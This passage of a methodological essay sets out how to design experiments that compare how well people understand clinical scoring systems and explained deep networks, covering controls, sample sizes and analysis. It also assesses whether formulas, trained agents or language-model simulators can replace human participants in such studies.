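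Researchers may also want to study acceptance itself. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) measures it separately from understanding and trust, by asking people how useful and easy to use they find an explanation and whether they intend to use it. In one group, felt understanding rose from 3.8 to 5.2 after a conversation with a chatbot about SHAP explanations, while the intention to use them rose only from 5.0 to 5.2. The answers varied a great deal, but they illustrate why a rating of understanding cannot replace a rating of acceptance, or the reverse. Ratings of effort and confusion are also useful because they can suggest why people did badly on a task.

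If nurses rated a scoring system as clearer than a deep network, a hospital would have some reason to expect fewer complaints about it. To show that the nurses understood the scoring system better, the hospital would still have to test them on scoring patients and catching wrong predictions.

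## Designing a fair test of the claim

None of the experiments described so far compares a scoring system with a deep network. Slack and colleagues gave people small networks, but their linear models had decimal weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a linear model as the black box, and Bell and colleagues used random forests. A direct comparison is possible, but researchers would first have to settle what the claim predicts and then separate the many differences between the two kinds of model.

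### Stating the claim so that it can fail

Researchers should fix the details of the experiment in advance. Otherwise, if it found no advantage for scoring systems, a defender of the claim could reply that the participants had too little practice or that the researchers had tested the wrong ability. *WebXAII* (2025) summarises advice from Van der Waa and colleagues, who recommend defining what an explanation should achieve and how that relates to the rest of the study, so that each hypothesis is explicit.

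One testable version of the claim compares two groups of adults without statistical training. Each person practises on 20 patients, using a five-item scoring system in one group and a deep network explained by feature attributions in the other. The hypothesis is that the scoring-system group will correctly predict their model's yes-or-no output for new patients at least 8 percentage points more often. The same advantage on what-if questions would be a separate hypothesis, tested separately, because people can succeed at one task and fail at the other.

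Twenty practice cases seem enough to learn a simple rule. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the group with fully correct heatmaps performed clearly above chance by the seventh of 20 practice trials, while the groups with worse heatmaps never did. A complicated model might need more practice, so researchers should repeat the experiment with a longer training period before concluding that people cannot learn it.

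The choice of 8 points is a judgement about how large a difference would matter. Baer and colleagues chose 10 points, or two extra errors in 20 predictions. On yes-or-no questions, an 8-point gap in correct answers can reflect a 16-point gap in how many people could work out the answer. If everyone who can't work it out guesses, 62% correct answers mean that 24% of people could work it out, and 54% mean that only 8% could.

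### An experiment with matched predictions

Researchers also have to decide whether the two models should make the same predictions. If the models do, as in the apartment-price experiments, any difference between the groups must come from what participants saw.

A scoring system can match the small stroke network described earlier. With 2 points for an earlier stroke, 1 each for age and hypertension, and a threshold of 2, it gives the same yes-or-no answer as the network for all eight kinds of patient.

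Models trained on real records will rarely agree so completely. The researchers could describe each patient by 15 yes-or-no facts, train a five-item scoring system and a deep network on the same records, and keep only patients for whom the outputs agree. For a what-if question, the outputs for the altered patient would have to agree too. The researchers would randomly assign participants to the scoring system, the network with attributions or one of the control groups described below, and show everyone the same patients and outputs.

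An attribution is calculated from the network's output for one patient, so showing it during the test can give the answer away. Arora and colleagues removed their highlights from the test reviews partly for this reason. It is fairer to let the scoring-system group keep its list of points, which is the same for every patient, and let the network group keep only the attributions for the 20 practice patients.

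Matching removes the network's main advantage. People use deep networks to capture patterns that a short sum would miss, but in the selected patients those patterns make no difference to the output. Matching can also make the two explanations almost identical. For a patient with all three items, the stroke network's attributions are the same as the scoring system's points. If the groups then did equally well, the result would show only that people can understand a network in cases where it behaves like a scoring system.

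### An experiment with different predictions

Comparing models without matching their accuracy is more realistic, because in practice a hospital chooses between models that differ in accuracy. But a difference in results could then come from people's understanding or from the quality of the model's advice. *Are you sure?* (Burkart, Robert and Huber, 2020) has this problem. In the study, 80 people predicted students' final grades, on a scale from 0 to 20, and revised each prediction after seeing a model's. One group saw predictions from a linear regression that was wrong by 4.64 points on average. The other three saw predictions from a random forest that was wrong by only 2.90 points, shown either alone or with one of two kinds of explanation.

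After seeing the advice, people with the linear model were wrong by 5.12 points and people with the unexplained forest by 4.51. The linear model gave worse advice, so the larger error doesn't show that people understood it less well. People also moved 59% of the way towards the linear model's prediction, compared with 42% for the unexplained forest's. Seeing how the linear model works may have led them to rely on it more, even though it was less accurate.

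An unmatched experiment can separate these effects if some participants see each model's outputs without any explanation. The participants would decide which patients to refer for further tests, and the researchers would draw the patients at random from records with known outcomes, so that each model was as accurate as usual. Suppose these were the shares of correct decisions (the numbers are invented):

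| | Outputs only | With points or attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring system | 70% | 75% |
| Deep network | 76% | 77% |

Seeing the scoring system's points helps participants more than seeing the network's attributions, adding 5 percentage points rather than 1. Participants still make better decisions with the network because its predictions are more accurate, so a hospital could accept both findings and choose the network.

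### Separating whole numbers, sparsity and linearity

If the scoring system won the matched experiment, the reason could be any of the properties that distinguish it from the network. A factorial design varies each property separately and tests the combinations:

| Property | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whole numbers | Decimals |
| Terms | 5 | 15 |
| Form | Linear | Some items count only in combination |
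| Presentation | Weights shown | Outputs only |

This gives 16 combinations. If the weights are hidden, participants can't tell whether they are whole numbers or decimals, so 12 groups are enough, eight that see the weights and four that don't.

The sleep apnoea score shows how to change the weights alone. Its points are 4, 4, 2, 2 and −6, and it predicts the condition if the total exceeds 1. All possible totals are even, so each is at least 1 away from the threshold. Researchers could replace the points with 4.13, 3.87, 2.21, 1.94 and −6.08 without changing any prediction, because this would shift a total by at most 0.61. Rounding a decimal model, as Liu and colleagues do, is less suitable because it can change the predictions.

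A third group could see these weights multiplied by 100, as 413, 387, 221, 194 and −608, with a threshold of 100. These are also whole numbers, but they are hard to add. Requiring whole numbers restricts a model very little if they can be large. Ustun and colleagues describe a setting of their method that allows weights up to 9,900, as long as only the first two digits vary. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) shows that large enough whole numbers can replace the weights of any linear model without making its decisions less useful. If people did as badly with 413 as with 4.13, the benefit would come from having fewer digits rather than from removing the decimal point.

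Two searches of the medical database PubMed and one of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment that isolates the effect of whole-number weights. Three searches could easily miss one, but developers offer much weaker evidence than an experiment. In *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014), medical collaborators commented that whole numbers made a sleep apnoea model easier to understand, because they showed how each feature related to the outcome and let other people check predictions for invented patients without a calculator. The first reason suggests that whole numbers help people answer what-if questions, and the second that they help with forward simulation. To test the second hypothesis, researchers should give a calculator to only half of the participants.

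Ustun and Rudin argue that small whole-number weights let users restate a score as a rule by listing the conditions that take the total over the threshold. They show that this is harder with a decimal model, but that model also contains an exact measurement, which would complicate the rule whatever its weight. The matched versions of the sleep apnoea score avoid this problem. Participants could write down every combination of conditions that leads to a "yes", and the researchers could count the mistakes.

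*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) showed clinicians scores produced by language-model agents beside scores from FasterRisk and asked which better matched the reasoning in clinical guidelines. The clinicians' opinions may help predict which score a hospital would adopt, but not which one its staff would use correctly.

To vary the number of terms, researchers can fit a 5-term model and a 15-term model to the same data, give each model to a different group, and test both groups on patients for whom the models make the same prediction. Both groups should see all 15 facts about each patient, so that they differ in the length of their model and not in the amount of information they have.

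Linearity can also vary independently of the other properties. The stroke network is nonlinear but has few terms and whole-number weights. The closest existing test of linear form is by Dervovic and colleagues, but their two models differed only in how they converted a total into a probability. In both models, each feature added a fixed amount to the total, so the experiment did not test features that matter only in combination.

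### Control groups

A participant can predict a model correctly without having understood its explanation. Three control groups show how often this happens.

One group sees no model and guesses what a model would predict from the patient's details. Its score measures how well people can predict the model's output using common sense alone. Another group practises with only the model's outputs, and its score measures how much people learn from examples. In the matched experiment, both models give the same outputs, so they can share one outputs-only group.

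The last group gets a placebo explanation, such as attribution bars of random length, because Dinu and colleagues found that people could do as well with random bars as with a linear model's real weights. Random bars may mislead people who trust them, so the group shown real attributions needs to do better than both the placebo group and the group shown only outputs. A scoring system with random points would be an even worse placebo, because participants would add them up and get wrong answers. A list of true but irrelevant facts about the disease, in the same layout, would be better.

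The comparison must also use a good explanation of the network. Suh and colleagues complain that researchers often compare their own method with a clearly worse one, for example one that contains grammatical errors. Researchers who favour scoring systems might design a clear list of points but use whatever attribution chart the software produces for the network. They could guard against this by asking a team that works on deep networks to design the network's explanation, and testing both explanations in a pilot study. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) keeps the screen layout the same for every explanation it compares. This is harder when one explanation is a list and the other a chart, but still worth attempting.

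### Choosing the patients

The test needs patients for whom the model's output is surprising, so that people can't do well by common sense alone. The sleep apnoea score gives a woman of 50 with a body mass index of 42 and no hypertension 2 + 2 − 6 = −2 points, so it predicts that she does not have the condition. Many people would expect someone with severe obesity to have it. The researchers can find such patients by asking the no-model group, or a pilot group, to guess. If these patients make up half of the test, anyone who always follows common sense will score about 50%.

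One set of ten patients is not enough, even if every participant answers ten questions. Dinu and colleagues found that success depended more on which listing a question was about than on who answered it. With only a few patients, an apparent advantage for one model could come from a lucky choice of patients. One solution is to give groups of participants different cases, as Arora and colleagues did with five cohorts and different test reviews for each. Another is to prepare 60 patients and draw ten at random for each participant.

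Some patients should be unusual cases that the model gets badly wrong, to test whether people notice its mistakes. In the matched experiment, both models have to make the same mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no real apartment that met this condition and had to invent one. The mistakes should include both overestimates and underestimates of risk, and they should have different causes. These patients should come last, because people who have seen a model fail may trust it less.

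The format of the questions also affects how many participants a test needs. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* gives an example in which participants choose, from a list, the change that would alter the model's prediction. With four options and one right answer, guessing succeeds only 25% of the time, so the researchers need fewer participants.

### Experts and memory

The claim matters most for people who use the models at work, so the experiment should include both experts and members of the public. Even trained experts can make mistakes when they use a score. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review of how hospitals respond to deteriorating patients, describes a simulation in which only 11% of trained nurses determined an early warning score correctly. In another study, staff miscalculated a newer score for 18.9% of patients.

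Other scores seem easier to use. In *Development and temporal validation of a clinical prediction score*, 42 doctors and nurses each scored 50 cases for the risk of a blood clot after hip fracture surgery. Their agreement about the risk category was 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They took an average of 2.8 minutes to calculate the score by hand. However, this agreement doesn't show that they chose the right category, or even that they calculated the same total, because different totals can fall in the same category. The study also had no decimal version of the score, so it can't show whether whole numbers helped.

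Experts should both answer questions about the model and make decisions about patients, because their medical knowledge may hinder them in the first task and help them in the second.

A further test a week later, taken without the model, would show what people remember. This matters for the argument that doctors can learn scoring systems by heart, though not for a nurse who always has the scoring system at hand. The researchers would need to check how many people in each group fail to return. If those who found the network difficult drop out, the network will seem easier to remember than it is.

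### What to measure

The main measure is accuracy above control, which is the share of correct answers in a group minus the share among people who saw only the outputs. Time should be reported too, because higher accuracy may not be useful if each prediction takes ten minutes. A short time alone is weak evidence of understanding, since people who give up also finish quickly.

If participants predict a risk instead of a yes or no, researchers can measure how far off they are. A person who guesses 30% when the model gives 35% understands the model better than one who guesses 80%.

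For unusual patients, the measure of correction should take direction into account, which the deviation in the apartment experiments did not. If m is the model's risk, p the participant's own estimate and t the best available estimate of the true risk, then:

correction = (m − p) ÷ (m − t)

Suppose the model predicts a 60% risk and the true risk is 20%. A participant who says 30% has corrected 30 of the 40 points of error, for a score of 0.75. One who says 60% scores 0, and one who says 70% scores −0.25 because the error has grown. A score above 1 means the participant overcorrected. The researchers also need to record how often people override the model when it is right, because someone who distrusts every prediction will catch all the mistakes.

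The quality of decisions depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a clinic would accept four needless referrals to find one more patient with the condition, each case found adds 1 point and each needless referral subtracts a quarter of a point. A participant who refers 30 out of 100 patients, 18 with the condition and 12 without, scores 18 − 12/4 = 15, while a participant who refers nobody scores 0.

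*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports recommendations from a seminar of specialists on evaluating explanations. One is to measure both how well people think they understand and how well they actually do, to see whether the two agree. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 37% of the people with the worst heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group performed close to chance. Another recommendation is to analyse questions individually, because a total score can hide that people failed every question of one kind.

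### How many people it takes

An experiment's power is its probability of detecting a difference that really exists. Suppose that 62% of answers are correct with the scoring system and 54% with the network. For 80% power, with the usual 5% limit for a two-sided test, each group needs this number of independent answers:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.54 × 0.46) ÷ (0.62 − 0.54)²

= 7.84 × 0.484 ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 593

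The value 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power.

Recruiting 593 people for one question each would be wasteful, but ten answers from one person give less information than ten answers from ten people, because someone who is good at arithmetic will tend to get all ten right. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.2, the researchers need 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many answers. That makes about 1,660 answers, or 167 people, in each group.

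Other choices change the number considerably:

| Design | People per group |
|---|---|
| Ten yes-or-no questions each | 167 |
| Forty yes-or-no questions each | 131 |
| Ten questions with four options each | about 70 |
| Ten yes-or-no questions, with a 0.5% limit | 282 |

Asking each person more questions helps only a little, because the answers still come from the same people. Offering four options instead of two helps much more. If 24% of one group and 8% of the other can work out the answer and the rest guess among four options, the groups will get 43% and 31% right. That 12-point gap is easier to detect than the 8-point gap with two options.

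The stricter limit comes from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets it for new claims about cause and effect. The guidelines cover trials that measure how access to AI changes what people can do, but the reasoning applies here too because nobody has yet tested the claim directly.

Many studies are much smaller. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study, and 21 of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated in advance that it needed about 53 people per condition, but it assumed a medium-sized effect, with more than half a standard deviation between the best and worst groups. Two groups of 53 would detect the 8-point difference described here only about 35% of the time.

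If experts are hard to find, each can use both models in random order, with a different disease for each model. Comparing each expert's results on the two models cancels out differences in general ability. With ten questions on each model, about 48 experts would be enough, provided that the scoring system helps all of them about equally.

The factorial experiment needs more people to test whether one property matters more in the presence of another, for example whether whole numbers help more in a long model. Detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of the same size. Four times the 334 people needed for two groups is 1,336, or 167 in each of the eight groups that see the weights. The four groups with hidden weights, also with 167 people each, bring the total to 2,004.

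### Analysing the answers

A mixed-effects analysis takes account of differences between people and between patients. In its simplest form:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × model + person + patient

The variable "model" is 1 for the scoring system and 0 for the network. The person term is high for people who do well on every question, and the patient term is high for patients whose cases everyone finds easy. The analysis treats both as random draws from larger populations, so its conclusion about b₁ can extend to people and patients outside the experiment. Because b₁ is in log-odds, the researchers should convert it to percentage points for readers.

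Ignoring the person term can make chance differences look statistically significant. Burkart and colleagues report significant differences of 0.28 to 0.41 standard deviations in how far people moved towards the advice, with 20 people in each group. Differences that small would not normally be significant with so few people, so the tests probably treated each group's 100 answers as independent.

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their hypotheses, the 8-point margin, the test patients, the number of participants and the rules for excluding people. If participants must pass a practice test on their model, the test will exclude more people from the harder model's group, and those who remain will make that model look easier than it is. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by checking that people understood the task before assigning them to a group.

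The published plan should also cover participants' use of chatbots. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unauthorised use of AI among the threats to such trials. A participant at home could photograph the list of points and have a chatbot add them up, which would hide any difficulty with the arithmetic. Running part of the experiment in a supervised room would show whether this affects the results.

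Reporting standards are still developing. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) calls for standard guidelines so readers can compare studies. For clinical systems, the EQUATOR Network lists the *Clinician-informed explainable artificial intelligence evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, published in 2025.

### Results that would refute the claim

Failing to find a significant difference does not show that the models are equally easy to understand, because the experiment may have been too small. Researchers can instead use an equivalence test to determine whether the data rule out differences as large as the chosen margin. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies between −8 and 8 points. If the true difference is zero, the test needs about 183 people per group for 80% power.

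If the scoring system led by 1 point, with an interval from −3.5 to 5.5, the claim stated above would be false for these people and this task, because the interval excludes a lead of 8 points. A lead of 4 points with an interval from 1 to 7 would also refute the claim, though it would show that a smaller advantage exists. If the interval ran from −2 to 12, the experiment would be inconclusive. Baer and colleagues applied similar rules, with a one-sided test, to two small differences in accuracy. They could rule out a meaningful drop between their two worst kinds of heatmap, but not between their two best.

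If people understand a scoring system better than a small network with all its weights shown, they will almost certainly also understand it better than a large network presented in the same way. But if they understand the scoring system and the small network equally well, they could still find a large network harder to understand. Defenders of the claim could then fairly ask for a second experiment before giving it up.

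In the unmatched experiment, the claim fails if showing people the scoring system's points improves their answers no more than showing them attributions does for the network. Better decisions with the network would not refute the claim, since the network's predictions could simply be better. The researchers should also judge each ability separately, because an average could hide differences between them. If people predict the scoring system's output more accurately but miss more of its mistakes, the claim holds for forward simulation but not for error detection.

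Integer coefficients might not help people understand a model even if scoring systems did better in every other comparison. If participants did as well with coefficients of 4.13 and 3.87 as with 4 and 4, with and without a calculator, the advantage would have to come from the small number of terms, the linear form or the visible weights.

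## Replacing human participants with formulas or language models

The factorial experiment outlined above would need about 2,000 people, and its results would cover only the models those people used. A developer who later redesigned the network's explanation would have to recruit again, and comparing ten explanations with 167 people each would take 1,670 people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, observe that most studies therefore compare only a few explanation methods, often chosen for their popularity. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers often have people judge only a small subset of written explanations because human evaluation is so slow and expensive.

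Doshi-Velez and Kim's functionally grounded evaluation is so common because it uses a proxy measure, which lets researchers run it without recruiting participants. The proxy can be a formula, such as a count of the non-zero weights, or a computer program that is tested in place of a person.

### When a proxy is valid

A proxy has to rank models in the same order as people's performance does, but it doesn't have to predict people's exact scores. The order has to match on each of forward simulation, what-if questions and error detection. The proxy also has to work for kinds of model that its developers didn't use when they designed it. For example, a formula fitted to decision trees might rank trees perfectly but be useless for comparing a tree with a network.

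The first apartment experiment shows how hard it is to replace participants. People guessed the two-feature model's predictions much more accurately when they saw its weights than when it was a black box. Counting features gives both versions the same value, so it doesn't measure this benefit. A program that applied the visible weights would make almost no errors with either two or eight features, so the eight-feature model with visible weights would rank above both black boxes, but people did worst with that model.

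Agreement with people on a handful of models is weak evidence for a proxy. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so a proxy that ranks them at random has a 1 in 6 chance of matching people's ranking. With six models, the chance is 1 in 720.

### Counting terms and operations

Counts are the easiest proxies to compute. Slack and colleagues' operation count was a better predictor of how long people took than of how accurate they were, and Lage and colleagues found that a newly defined concept slowed people about six times as much as an extra line. Researchers could correct for such differences by giving each kind of step its own weight, but a weighted count would still be unsuitable for comparing a scoring system with a network that people know only through an explanation.

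The small stroke network illustrates the problem. For a patient with all three items, its attributions equal the points in the matching scoring system, so any formula that uses only these numbers must give both models the same value. But a participant who used the numbers to predict the patient's total without hypertension would be right about the scoring system and wrong about the network.

Counting the network's operations doesn't measure how well a person understands an attribution chart, because the reader doesn't perform those operations. Their number also stays the same however good or bad the explanation is.

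More elaborate formulas have similar gaps. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, measure the complexity of an attribution by its entropy. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total, ignoring minus signs, then:

complexity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

The formula gives 1.39 for four equal shares and 0.94 for shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, so an explanation dominated by one feature counts as simpler. For a patient with all five items of the sleep apnoea score, it gives almost the same result for the whole-number points (1.52) as for the matching decimal weights (1.53), though the whole numbers are much easier to add up.

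### Training a second model to take the test

In automated simulatability, a second model takes the participant's place. Researchers give this model, which they call an agent or simulator, explanations of the first model's predictions and have it predict the first model's outputs. They compare it with an agent that gets no explanations:

gain = share correct with explanations − share correct without

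Suppose a network classifies 100 film reviews. An agent without explanations predicts 70 of the network's outputs correctly, one with highlighted words predicts 78, and one with written reasons predicts 73. The highlights add 8 correct predictions and the reasons add 3, so the researchers would prefer the highlights.

Sun and colleagues trained agents to imitate two language networks, BERT and BART, in deciding whether one sentence follows from another and in checking claims against evidence. The explanations marked single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases helped the agents most in 9 of 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 points on the F1 score, an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

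They did not give people the same test. They call the method a reliable proxy, citing earlier work by Pruthi and colleagues as evidence that agents' results correlate strongly with people's, but also recommend supplementary human studies. They argue that automated studies are consistent while human studies can contradict one another, but a formula can also be consistently wrong.

Their agents also saw highlights for the test inputs. The choice of highlighted words can hint at the network's answer, although Sun and colleagues argue that the highlights don't reveal it because the words are already in the input. For example, if the method highlights "not" mainly when the network answers "contradiction", an agent can learn that association without learning how the network processes the sentence.

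To compare agents with people on forward simulation, Chen and colleagues used Hase and Bansal's results on the income network. Agents trained on 1,000 examples scored 100% with LIME, 94% with anchor rules and 89% without an explanation, while people scored 82%, 76% and 71%. The three conditions rank in the same order for agents and people, but people's scores were uncertain by 7 to 9 points in either direction.

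For a what-if question, 80 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 for each kind of explanation, had to say whether a model's output would rise if a given feature increased. They practised on 15 cases and then answered 15 more.

| Explanation | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
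| Generalised additive model | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

LIME clearly came first for both agents and people. Agents with 16 examples ranked the other methods in the same order as people did, and agents with 1,000 examples reversed that order. These smaller differences may all be due to chance, so the experiment supports using agents to find large differences but gives little evidence that they can detect small ones. Chen and colleagues draw the same conclusion and intend their agents to inform human studies, not replace them.

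They found a similar pattern when the task was to detect that someone had filled in missing ages with the average age. Agents scored 100% with SHAP, 100% with an additive model and 76% with LIME, and people scored 67%, 64% and 48% respectively.

Testing an explanation on a trained agent mainly measures whether it contains the necessary information, not how much effort a person needs to extract that information or whether people will misread it. Points of 4 and 413 can carry the same information, and a computer adds either easily. Such a test would therefore probably show no benefit from small whole numbers, even if they helped people greatly.

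### Language models that bypass the explanation

A language model can read the same instructions and examples as a human participant, so researchers don't need to train a new agent for each task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models in this role use the explanations they receive.

Four language models, Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, served as simulators that predicted the outputs of text classifiers. The six datasets covered film reviews, news, emotions and short biographies labelled by profession. In most conditions, a simulator received 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. The explanations were LIME attributions, written reasons, or lists of words describing the classifier's internal features. They never covered the new texts,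 so they could not directly reveal the classifier's outputs for those texts.

One of the two controls gave the simulator only the task description and the class names, and the other added the 20 examples without explanations. The researchers also chose the texts so that the classifier misclassified half of them, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would match the classifier only 50% of the time.

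For three of the four simulators, average scores were about 64% to 68% with or without explanations. The word lists generally added one to three percentage points. Attributions clearly helped only Qwen, and written reasons did not reliably help any simulator. Llama scored lower with explanations, and the drop was significant in four of five comparisons.

The simulators' answers also changed little between conditions. Any two conditions produced the same answer 77% to 90% of the time, even when one gave the simulator only the task and class names. On the IMDB film reviews, simulators with only that information gave the true answer more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier on about half of the reviews, as one would expect if they were judging the reviews themselves.

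On several other datasets, simulators without examples or explanations matched the classifier more than 70% of the time, so they must have made the same mistake on at least 40% of the texts it got wrong. A simulator can therefore predict a classifier fairly well just because the same texts are difficult for both.

This undermines the score. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of reviews correctly and the researchers test a simulator on a random sample of them. A simulator that judges every review correctly will match the classifier 90% of the time, whether the explanation is accurate, misleading or absent. Neither its high score nor its gain of zero is evidence about the quality of the explanation.

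Simulators generally scored lower when they were explicitly told to reproduce another classifier's output. Poché and colleagues also replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that simulators could not answer from general knowledge alone. They then added an explanation that deliberately contained nothing about how the classifier worked, only which class each label stood for (for example, "Class_0" meant "surgeon"). Simulators scored higher with it than with any real explanation, and 13.8 points higher on average than with no explanation.

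Poché and colleagues do not claim that the simulators ignored the explanations completely. The gains were clearest on emotions that are hard to tell apart, where general knowledge helps less. The simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason step by step, so larger ones might make better use of explanations.

The experiment had no human participants, which makes the small gains hard to interpret. Hase and Bansal's students also gained only one point from LIME on film reviews. Simulators and people might both gain little because the explanations are poor, or each might gain little for a different reason. Rankings of explanations may also depend on the task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, another study from 2026, used what-if questions, and Poché and colleagues report that it found written reasoning much more helpful than attributions.

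### Simulated participants as a pilot

The strongest argument for substitutes is that they can improve an experiment before people take part. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns a published study into a computer program. The program presents the study's materials to language models and records their answers. Each model has its own settings and, if the researcher wishes, an invented background. The tool also flags missing or contradictory details in the published description.

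Twelve social scientists, all with experience with simulated participants, each tried the tool on a study they knew well. They reviewed 98 issues it flagged, between 4 and 15 per study. All of them wanted to use the tool before collecting human data, and all rated its value for research at 6 or 7 out of 7. In one paper, the tool found that the rating scale in the methods section differed from the one in the experiment.

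The tool's comparison of documents revealed that mistake before any simulated participant had answered a question. The evaluation covered whether researchers found the tool useful, but not whether simulated answers resembled those of the original participants. Liu, Shang and colleagues say that claims about people still require evidence from people.

Piloting a study with simulated participants is useful even if their answers are unrealistic. In the sleep apnoea score, for example, a patient with a body mass index of 40 or over must also get the points for 30 or over. Generating what-if questions by switching single items on and off could therefore create impossible patients, and a simulated run might expose this before 334 people saw the questions.

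Trained agents can also help researchers decide what to show people. Chen and colleagues found that agents needed many cases to detect the altered ages. With SHAP, the agents scored 63% when given one case, 84% when given ten and nearly 100% when given 100. The researchers therefore gave human participants charts that summarised 1,000 cases. If a well-trained agent cannot answer a question from the material, participants probably cannot either, unless they know something the agent does not. An agent's success is less informative, because people may still find the material too hard.

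### Evidence needed before substitutes replace people

To justify replacing participants with a formula or language model, researchers would have to give people and the substitute the same questions about scoring systems, longer linear models, trees and deep networks with explanations. They should design the substitute using some of these kinds of model and test whether it correctly ranks how well people understand the others. It should also reproduce people's typical errors, such as guessing a model's prediction less accurately after seeing eight weights than after seeing none.

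A proxy that passes may stop working once developers optimise their models for it, as SLIM optimises for the number of terms. Sun reports a related problem with automatic measures of whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Training a model to do better on one measure often failed to improve its results on others. Researchers would therefore need to test people again on models optimised for the proxy.

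Published experiments are a poor test of language models because the models' training data may include the results. A more convincing test would record the simulators' predictions for a new experiment before any people take part.
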